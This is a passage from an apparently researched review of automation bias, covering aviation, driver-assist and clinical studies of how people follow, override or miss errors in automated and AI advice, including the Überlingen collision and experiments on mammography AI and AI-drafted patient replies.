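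Her deepest objection is that when a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, the operator has no clear basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". A partial remedy is to have the computer work by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too large to correct.

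*Ironies of Automation* supports its argument with a few studies and anecdotes, but it does not measure how often operators miss things, which later experiments did.

### Watching an imperfect monitor

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the instruments for malfunctions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the set-up in more detail for a group of 24 adults. Every ten minutes, 16 malfunctions occurred across four gauges. For half the participants, the routine consistently detected either 14 or 9 of the 16, while for the others it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. When the routine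 missed a malfunction, the participant had ten seconds to spot it and press a key.

The researchers told everyone that the routine was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed. Participants whose routine kept changing were soon catching more than 80% of its misses, while those with a constant routine caught a small share for as long as it ran. The researchers switched the routine off for the final 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but never caught up, although the two groups had earlier been about equally good at doing the job by hand.

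People whose constant routine missed seven of every 16 malfunctions were about as inattentive as people whose routine missed two, and the difference was not significant. The subgroups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but the result suggests that people relax when a system is predictable, even if its performance is mediocre.

The 1993 experiments also included a version in which watching the instruments was the only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This complicates Bainbridge's claim but doesn't refute it, since these failures came every few minutes and the failures she had in mind might come once a year. It shows that people can monitor a machine for half an hour when they have nothing else to do. They stop when other work competes for their attention. In the 1992 set-up, the researchers had asked participants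 to focus on the other two tasks, so participants neglected the monitoring partly because they were following instructions. Later theories of why people stop checking build on this competition for attention.

### Better on average, worse when the aid is wrong

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft while responding to the same 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a point on the map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always correct.

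| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 unannounced events | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, of the 88 other events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while the students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none, although they could have caught each error by glancing at another part of the screen.

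Yet the students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the routine events and about six fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed, for a net gain of five. That benefit would disappear if an error on one of those 12 events did 1.8 times as much harm as an error on a routine one. In a cockpit, obeying a false instruction could easily do more harm than that.

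Students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81 or 82% when it was actually 94%. Too much faith in the aid therefore doesn't adequately explain why they followed it. Those who agreed most strongly that it let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, but they answered that question afterwards and may have been describing what they had just done.

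Students earning course credit have little at stake, but professionals made similar errors. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots experienced with computerised cockpits through simulated flights that included a false engine-fire warning. According to Aviation Today (2000), the pilots had been reminded of five other indicators that would accompany a real fire. They later said that a warning message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire, but in the simulator they had shut down the engine based on the message. Some also remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared, which is a problem for any audit that relies on asking people whether they checked.

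Adding a second person did not help in another of Skitka's experiments. She had 48 students work alone and 48 pairs work together, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the individuals. The copilots also had multiplication problems to do, so the experiment is a fair imitation of working with a busy colleague but does not test the effect of a second person with nothing else to do. Telling students they must verify each message made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside it. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of missed events.

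### When pilots are supposed to obey

Pilots should follow instructions from the Traffic Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, without checking them first, which is the reverse of the usual advice. TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will be at its closest. At high altitude, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, it issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before that point. The crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", and the crew should be climbing at 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds. The two aircraft's units coordinate, so if one crew is told to climb, the other is told to descend.

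A resolution advisory is advice in that nothing happens until a pilot acts on it. But international rules now require pilots to follow it even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Aircraft can collide when their crews work to different rules, as happened over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002.

A Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet at night. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations ten feet apart while his visual conflict alert and main telephone system were down for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's collision avoidance system, TCAS, advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot objected, "It says 'climb'", but the commander answered that the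 controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the advisories, repeated his instruction. The Boeing's pilots followed their TCAS advisory, so both aircraft descended. They collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people aboard.

The Tupolev's crew had some reason to follow the controller, because their manual described air traffic control as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing operator's manual gave priority to TCAS. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), the German investigators' report, lists these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the systemic causes. Seventeen months before the collision, two Japan Air Lines aircraft had nearly collided in a similar way, after a controller mixed up their flight numbers and one crew followed him instead of TCAS.

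If both crews had ignored TCAS, the controller's instruction would probably have worked, with the Boeing staying at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev passing about 1,100 feet below it. It would also have worked for both crews to follow TCAS. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Delegating to TCAS is unusual because the value of obeying it depends on the other crew obeying too, so a pilot who uses independent judgement can cause a collision that TCAS would have prevented.

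The pilots also have no good way to check the instruction. Their traffic display is too imprecise for choosing a manoeuvre, and talking to the controller could use up the time they need to escape. TCAS intervenes only after the ordinary means of separating aircraft have apparently failed, so deferring to the controller means trusting a safeguard that may have broken down. The instruction is narrow and brief, and the crew then returns to ordinary flying.

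The arrangement is also defensible because it is open. Regulators decided in advance that pilots should defer, published the rule and can answer for it. Nobody later cites the pilot's compliance as evidence that a human weighed the case. The caseworker with ten minutes and no transcript defers just as much, but her agency tells the claimant that she decided.

Pilots don't always obey an advisory, even when an official rule requires it. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to see what pilots did after receiving advisories. A summary article, Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?*, classes only 38% of advisories as followed and 58% as ignored or flown in the opposite direction. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots still flew almost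 a third incorrectly. Airbus, citing the same research, puts 29.8% in a milder category, in which the crew responded but fell short of the target. The totals evidently depend heavily on how soon and how strictly researchers measure compliance. Radar also can't distinguish a pilot who rejected the advice from one who was startled or slow. According to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol, the agency behind the study, concedes that it is poorly placed to say whether safety suffered.

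Still, these results contrast oddly with the false-fire experiment. Pilots there shut down a healthy engine because of one wrong message, yet many pilots fail to correctly fly a valid advisory that they have orders to obey. To address this, Airbus offers a function in which the autopilot flies the manoeuvre or the flight director guides the pilot through it. It makes sense to stop depending on the pilot's reactions if everyone agrees that the pilot should not be deciding.

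### A month with a car that steers

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver remains responsible and must watch the road at all times. Drivers get no simulator training for this, and most teach themselves on public roads.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, and MIT's AgeLab followed 20 Massachusetts drivers for a month in a study published in 2020. Ten of them drove a Volvo that could both steer and control its speed. By the end of the month, these ten were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as they had been at the start. Once used to the system, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Ten people is a very small sample, but the study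 tracked changes in the same drivers over a month, which a one-afternoon experiment could not have done.

Carmakers respond by monitoring the driver. A sensor in the steering wheel can detect hands, or at least a slight pull, but this gives little indication of where the driver is looking. A camera can follow the head and eyes, but a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. The same two institutions reported in 2024 on 14 people who drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month and together set off 3,858 attention warnings. As the weeks passed, fewer warnings escalated because drivers had learned to respond in time, but they also went back to other activities sooner after a warning stopped. The warnings had taught them to do what the monitoring system required, which is only loosely related to watching the road.

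American regulators had already concluded that Tesla's safeguards were too weak. In December 2023, after an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update added more prominent alerts and more checks on the driver. Four months later the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Other companies' systems also had weak safeguards. In 2024 the Insurance Institute rated the safeguards on 14 partial-automation systems and judged 11 of them poor and only one acceptable.

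### What carries over to AI advice

Pilots go through selection, years of training and regular simulator sessions. The typical user of an AI system has had none of that, so it would be optimistic to expect office workers to be more vigilant than pilots. Checking was also unusually quick and easy in the classic experiments. The correct answer was on the same screen, on gauges that were never wrong, and people still followed most of the false instructions. A student in those experiments could check an instruction in a second, but someone reviewing a drafted ruling has no such gauge and may need an hour with the file.

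Other differences favour the reviewer. An aircraft keeps moving while the pilot thinks, and the simulated malfunctions disappeared after ten seconds, but a reviewer can take longer over a draft. The reviewer also has to respond to each draft, whereas an autopilot can run for hours without a response, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit does not translate into a limit on reading drafts. Some AI systems run for long periods with a person nominally watching, and these are much more like an autopilot.

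Pilots also get more feedback on errors than people who review draft rulings. When an aircraft drifts from its altitude, the altimeter continues to show the error, and sooner or later a controller or another instrument is likely to expose it. A ruling that omits a document looks the same a year after it is signed, so the reviewer may never learn that she missed anything. Each time she signs a draft and no problem surfaces, she has another reason to expect that the next one will be fine.

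The percentages from these experiments therefore shouldn't serve as forecasts for people reviewing text or scores. Comparing people with and without the tool is more useful. An office could find, as Skitka did, that its staff make fewer mistakes overall with the tool but many more when the tool is wrong.

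## When do clinicians follow, override or catch wrong AI advice?

Doctors dismiss most of the warnings that prescribing software shows them. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about harmful drug interactions and found an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Yet experienced radiologists often accept an AI's incorrect reading of a mammogram. It seems unlikely that doctors are far too sceptical of software when prescribing but far too trusting of it when reading scans.

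Part of the contradiction comes from comparing an override rate for all alerts with an acceptance rate for wrong readings only. If most alerts are false alarms, a doctor can override nearly all of them and still show good judgement.

### Why doctors dismiss drug alerts

Many alerts are false alarms. Pharmaceutical Press cites a study of an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the alerts, and the researchers thought most of those overrides were right. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right about 93% of the time. A radiologist who accepts everything from an accurate AI will also usually be right, so both are doing what has usually worked.

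Dismissing an alert is also quick. In *Pharmacogenomic panel testing for personalized supportive oncology*, a small study of genetic drug alerts, the median time to review an alert was seven seconds, which is hardly enough to check a patient's history. At that pace, emergency department staff would spend only about a minute and a half reading alerts for each appropriate one they found.

Whether clinicians follow advice also depends on when they see it. A drug alert usually appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, so following it means reversing a decision. An AI mark on a mammogram can appear while the radiologist is still forming a view. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians who saw an AI's suggestion before making their own judgement were more likely to defer to it. A drafted reply to a patient makes deferring easier still, since sending it takes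 less work than writing another.

An alert recorded as overridden may still have been followed. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital, of which physicians overrode 92.2%. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). So in about 60% of overrides, physicians said they would follow the recommendation while still prescribing the drug. But selecting a reason from a menu doesn't show that they did the monitoring.

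Doctors follow alerts much more often when the alerts concern something specific to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about patients whose genes affect how they process common painkillers. Prescribers accepted 63% of the warnings overall, but only 40% when the patient had taken such a drug before, which implies 96% for other patients. A patient's history with a drug is a sensible reason to discount a general warning about it, so prescribers probably gave many of these overrides some thought. Acceptance also varied widely between specialties, which could explain part of the difference between the two groups of patients.

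These findings don't show that overriding alerts is safe. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another. Only five of the 44 studies they reviewed looked at clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, another systematic review, describes the alerts' effect on patients as unproven. Doctors do still act on some alerts, including wrong ones. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which erroneous alerts led to more prescribing errors overall.

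### Ten readers and sixty mammograms

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how radiology readers respond when a commercial AI gets a mammogram wrong. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with an AI product from Lunit, which scored suspicious areas from 0 to 100 and marked every area that scored at least 10. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes.

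The researchers deliberately chose many cases the AI had got wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. In the rest, it had correctly marked 26 cancers and left six normal mammograms unmarked.

The median share of the 14 AI-missed cancers that readers recognised fell from 71% (ten cancers) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a p-value of 0.002. With ten readers, that is the smallest value the exact version of the researchers' test can produce, and it requires all ten to change in the same direction. So it appears that every reader found fewer of these cancers with the AI.

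For false alarms, readers' specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%, although one would expect a false alarm to make them recall more healthy women. In an accompanying editorial, a radiologist took the rise as a sign that experienced readers had judged the false alarms well.

Readers who seemed to reject the AI's false alarms may instead have been following its advice. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram on which the AI had marked three areas, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Without AI, six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall, but with it only two did. A reader already worried about a shadow might find a score of 10 reassuring. If so, the AI's marks worked as advice not to recall the patient.

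Both changes also point towards fewer recalls, as would happen if readers had simply become less willing to recall anyone by the second round. Everyone read without AI first, so practice or a vague memory of the cases could explain some of the difference. Having half the readers start with AI would have controlled for this. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying that eye movements changed only where the AI was wrong, which is evidence against a general change between rounds. Checking whether readers also found fewer of the 26 cancers that the AI had marked would be a better test.

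The eye-tracking differences were statistically significant but small. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixated 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it, a drop of about 6%. On the false alarms, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. Such slight changes seem unlikely to explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had previously found. Readers may have looked at many of the tumours and judged them harmless.

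Other mammography studies found more encouraging overall effects from AI. In a study of 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms described by Hall (2025), readers using a different AI tool looked longer at the areas containing lesions and were slightly better at separating cancers from normal cases. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* mentions research, published a week after the Taib study, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. These findings are compatible with the loss on missed cancers. Skitka's students also performed better overall with an aid that led them into particular errors.

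The size of the effect is hard to interpret, partly because of the case mix. Forty of the 60 cases contained cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening, and the AI was wrong in 28. Readers who noticed how often it failed may have trusted it less than they would trust a better product. The readers also had little previous experience with AI, and the percentage is based on only 14 missed cancers.

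The researchers advise vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. Marking more areas is the easiest way to do that, but cases with four or more marks already took longer to read than cases with none (a median of 34 seconds versus 25). An AI that marks nearly everything would also have the same problem as the drug alerts.

### Experience and time pressure

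An older experiment found an even larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly:

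| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to grade the mammogram correctly, but they still got most of these grades wrong. The gaps in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions overstate the harm from wrong ones, because they also include the help from right ones. For example, a radiologist who would have graded 65% of the mammograms correctly alone could have gained 15 points from right suggestions and lost 45 from wrong ones, for a total gap of 60 points.

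AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a newer study, led by Pesapane, that used real AI output but shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible. When six radiologists saw the advice before deciding, they followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of the altered cases. When they saw it after an initial reading, they abandoned a correct answer in 33.9% of the altered cases. The two rates are not quite comparable, because some first readings were probably wrong already, leaving no correct answer to abandon. The two least experienced radiologists were again the most susceptible, but with two people in each group, this only weakly supports Dratsch's result.

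In the pathology experiment described earlier, Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by setting a ten-second limit for half of the samples. The 28 experts abandoned correct assessments equally often with and without the limit, in 19 of 280 AI-assisted estimates in each condition. But time pressure drew their estimates closer to the AI's. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

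When experts switched to a wrong answer, their estimates missed the true percentage of tumour cells by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues think this suggests that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But each condition had only 19 such cases and the errors varied widely, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The shift in weights is firmer evidence because it uses all 560 estimates.

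The AI's influence is an example of anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards the first figure they see. The effect was weaker when the AI's estimate was worse than the expert's own, but it did not disappear. Reliance averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), and was about 0.06 lower with each step up through four bands of experience. The experts were more confident with AI than without it, and relied on it more when they felt more confident. A doctor's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the AI has influenced the answer.

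The AI still made the experts more accurate on average. With the countdown running, their average error was 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with AI, so a pathologist in a hurry had good reason to rely on it. Resisting AI advice can also make decisions worse. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. Medical Economics describes research in which adding a human checker to an AI that outperformed people made the results worse. Senior doctors' confidence, which protects them from bad advice, may also lead them to reject good advice.

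### When patients contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians correct for wrong AI advice when they can see how their patients fare. It recruited physicians online, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

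The classification was unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each type of patient. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct answer as the difference between the two recovery rates.

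| Experiment and AI label | Patients given the drug, of 30 | Effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, high sensitivity | 26.8 | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, low sensitivity | 16.7 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, high sensitivity | 23.5 | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, low sensitivity | 11.0 | 47.2 | 0 |

Because the physicians trusted the label, they collected poor evidence about it. In the first experiment they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. They split the "low sensitivity" patients more evenly between treatment and no treatment, and their average rating for that group was almost exactly right. Trusting the label also led the average physician to treat ten fewer "low sensitivity" patients, and about five fewer patients recovered as a result.

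The ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so some physicians may have taken "effective" to mean how often patients got better after the drug. If so, the second experiment's correct answer of zero is a somewhat unfair standard for their ratings. But this misunderstanding cannot explain why physicians rated the drug about 20 points more effective where the AI had predicted that it would work, because treated patients recovered equally often in both groups.

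In the first experiment, neither participants' positive attitudes to AI nor their belief that this system was reliable detectably predicted how much the label affected treatment. The students in Skitka's study also followed an aid whose reliability they underestimated.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians had no medical histories and were not told whether anyone had validated the AI. Many probably assumed that someone had, as they might with a new system at work. General practitioners also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and a few dozen outcomes may not seem like one. This is a fair defence of how they treated the first few patients, but it is less convincing after 60, especially since they could have tested the label by withholding the drug from a few more patients, with no risk to any real person.

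### Bad AI advice or just bad advice?

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model that newer ones now outperform. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

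Three physicians who did not know the group assignments graded the reasoning. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group with some wrong advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the advice, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger. Averaging over all six cases would also reduce the measured effect, since the second group received wrong advice on only three.

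Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors caused automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source has this effect. A doctor with a mistaken referral letter or an out-of-date textbook might have done just as badly, in which case the trial would only confirm that misinformation harms diagnosis.

The trial can't settle this because both groups received AI advice. Part of the 14-point gap may therefore come from the second group not getting helpful advice in three cases, on top of any harm from the errors. The trial's registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, suggests mechanisms such as diffusion of responsibility and overconfidence in technology, but a score for the finished diagnosis can't show whether a wrong answer came from one of these or was an ordinary mistake.

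To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give doctors the same wrong diagnosis under different labels. One group would believe it came from an AI, another would believe it came from a colleague, and a third would get no advice. If both kinds of advice lowered accuracy equally, Zwaan and colleagues would be right that the effect is not specific to AI. A larger drop under the AI label would support Qazi's interpretation.

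*Do as AI say* reports most of this comparison for chest X-rays. Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and doctors in internal and emergency medicine about 38% better. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI rather than a human did not significantly change either group's accuracy, although radiologists rated the advice labeled as AI lower in quality. The label may still have a modest effect, but it would be much smaller than the effect of whether the advice was accurate.

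However, a follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used the same materials with only correct advice and found that physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI. This suggests that an AI label can increase reliance, but without any wrong advice, the study cannot show that the label makes errors more persuasive. The label also mattered in the trust game described earlier, though its players were not doctors.

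The X-ray evidence supports Zwaan and colleagues' view of labels. If they are right, teaching doctors to check advice of any kind would help more than teaching them to be warier of AI in particular. But hospitals still have reasons to worry about AI specifically. Software can give advice on every case and repeat the same mistake in all of them, whereas a colleague gives an opinion on only a few difficult cases.

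### From case sets to clinics

Most of this evidence comes from doctors who knew that they were in a study and that their answers would not harm a patient. epocrates, describing a review of diagnostic AI, likewise criticizes the wider field for drawing nearly all its data from written cases and simulated tasks. A doctor in a clinic has to find the relevant facts, which have already been selected in a written case, and the patient may mention something that makes the AI's suggestion look clearly wrong. In NHS breast screening, two people also normally read each mammogram, so the second might catch what the first missed.

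Laboratory studies also don't measure how often AI gives wrong advice in practice, and the harm depends on that rate. Suppose 80 of every 10,000 women screened have cancer and the AI misses eight. If the Taib result carried over exactly, a reader would find 5.7 of those eight without AI and 3.1 with it, or about 2.6 fewer. AI would make up for this loss if it improved detection of the other 72 by just under four percentage points. The 60 selected cases can't show whether a screening programme would find more cancers overall with AI.

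Doctors' behaviour may also change over months of use. They may learn where a tool fails, or they may stop checking its advice once it has been right for long enough. Studies of colonoscopy have also raised the worry that doctors' own skills decline. Pesapane points to an earlier generation of mammography software that American clinics adopted widely before studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

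The evidence from routine care is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart tracings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. The patients were real, and researchers had not planted the errors. Clinicians caught the other three-quarters, a better record than in most of the experiments.

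*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a recent randomised trial in real clinics, found no sign that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but if the chatbot usually reached the conclusions doctors would have reached on their own, the two groups' notes would look alike even if doctors had copied it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

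The editorial on the Taib study recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases, because an update to the software or the scanner can change its accuracy. These tests would detect a failing tool but would not show whether radiologists had noticed the failure. To check this, a screening programme could review cancers that emerged between screening rounds, comparing what the AI had displayed with what the radiologist had decided. If the programme had also hidden the AI's marks in a random share of cases, it could compare how often radiologists missed such cancers with and without the marks.

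## What happens when AI writes the first draft?

A recommendation answers a question someone has already asked, such as whether a mammogram shows cancer. A draft also determines which questions come up, because it sets what the text mentions, in what order and in what tone. A writer can therefore edit every sentence and still keep the draft's framing.

Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux who wrote to her doctor about persistent nausea. The AI's draft suggested changes to her diet, while her doctor asked whether she might be pregnant. A doctor who started from that draft could have corrected the dietary advice without ever raising pregnancy.

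The example comes from a study of primary care messages at Dartmouth. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how often replies contained various kinds of content:

| Reply contains | Clinicians | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
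| A medical plan | 19% | 82% |

The AI drafts came from three small models with minimal instructions. Some of the clinicians were working from a list of themes that included asking questions, so busy doctors may ask fewer than these clinicians did. But a difference this large means that a doctor who would have asked for more information often starts with a finished answer. The minimal instructions are partly responsible, because the share of drafts with symptom questions rose from 2% to 26% when the prompt briefly described the themes.

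Doctors can keep a draft's framing and still make the medical decisions. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a reply in which the physician kept the draft's greeting, its order of topics and its wishes for a safe trip to Thailand. The draft had offered to prescribe a new dose, but the physician raised concerns about its strength and asked what the patient thought.

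### Planted errors in replies to patients

In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to simulated patient messages and could edit each one before "sending" it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in the four flawed drafts. One misspelled a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

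In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts containing four errors and missed about two-thirds of them on average. At least 13 physicians (65%) missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use.

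The experiment had no group answering the same messages without drafts, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the drafts caused. A physician writing from scratch would not have copied the misspelling but might still have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug.

The four errors also call for different kinds of checking. A reader can spot a misspelled drug on the page, but has to think of a blood clot warning independently to notice that it is missing. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, makes the same point about omissions. It also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those reviewers did much better than the physicians, but checking a transcript against what someone said is a narrower task than checking that a reply covers everything it should.

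Doctors sometimes leave an AI draft unchanged even when they notice that it differs from their own advice. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine Indian eye surgeons answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery, writing some answers from scratch and editing AI drafts for others. When the surgeons could edit the text directly, they changed only 34 of 144 drafts. One draft told patients to wait a week before washing their hair. The surgeon reading it would have said two weeks, but he left it because it was "not completely wrong".

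The surgeons spent an average of 28 seconds on each AI draft and 52 seconds on each answer they wrote from scratch. The drafts they edited took 50 seconds, so nearly all the time saved came from drafts they left unchanged. Those took about 21 seconds each, enough to read about 60 words but not to think much about what was missing.

Leaving the drafts alone did not make the answers worse overall. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer was written, rated the AI-assisted answers as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven of those produced by directly editing an AI draft. However, the questions were general, so there was no individual patient's history to overlook.

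One surgeon thought a hospital would want all its doctors to give the same advice about when patients should return after surgery. That is reasonable if the hospital has chosen the advice, but if "one week" only came from the model's draft, the hospital ends up with a policy that no one decided on.

### Why clinicians discard most drafts and still miss errors

Clinicians appear to be much more selective in live use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one health system where staff used 12% of 21,323 drafts and another where they used about 20%. In a third, clinicians used 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a later period that also included nurses, but only 2.6% of drafts went out with minimal edits or none. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also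 reports low adoption in live pilots and a near-universal need for edits.

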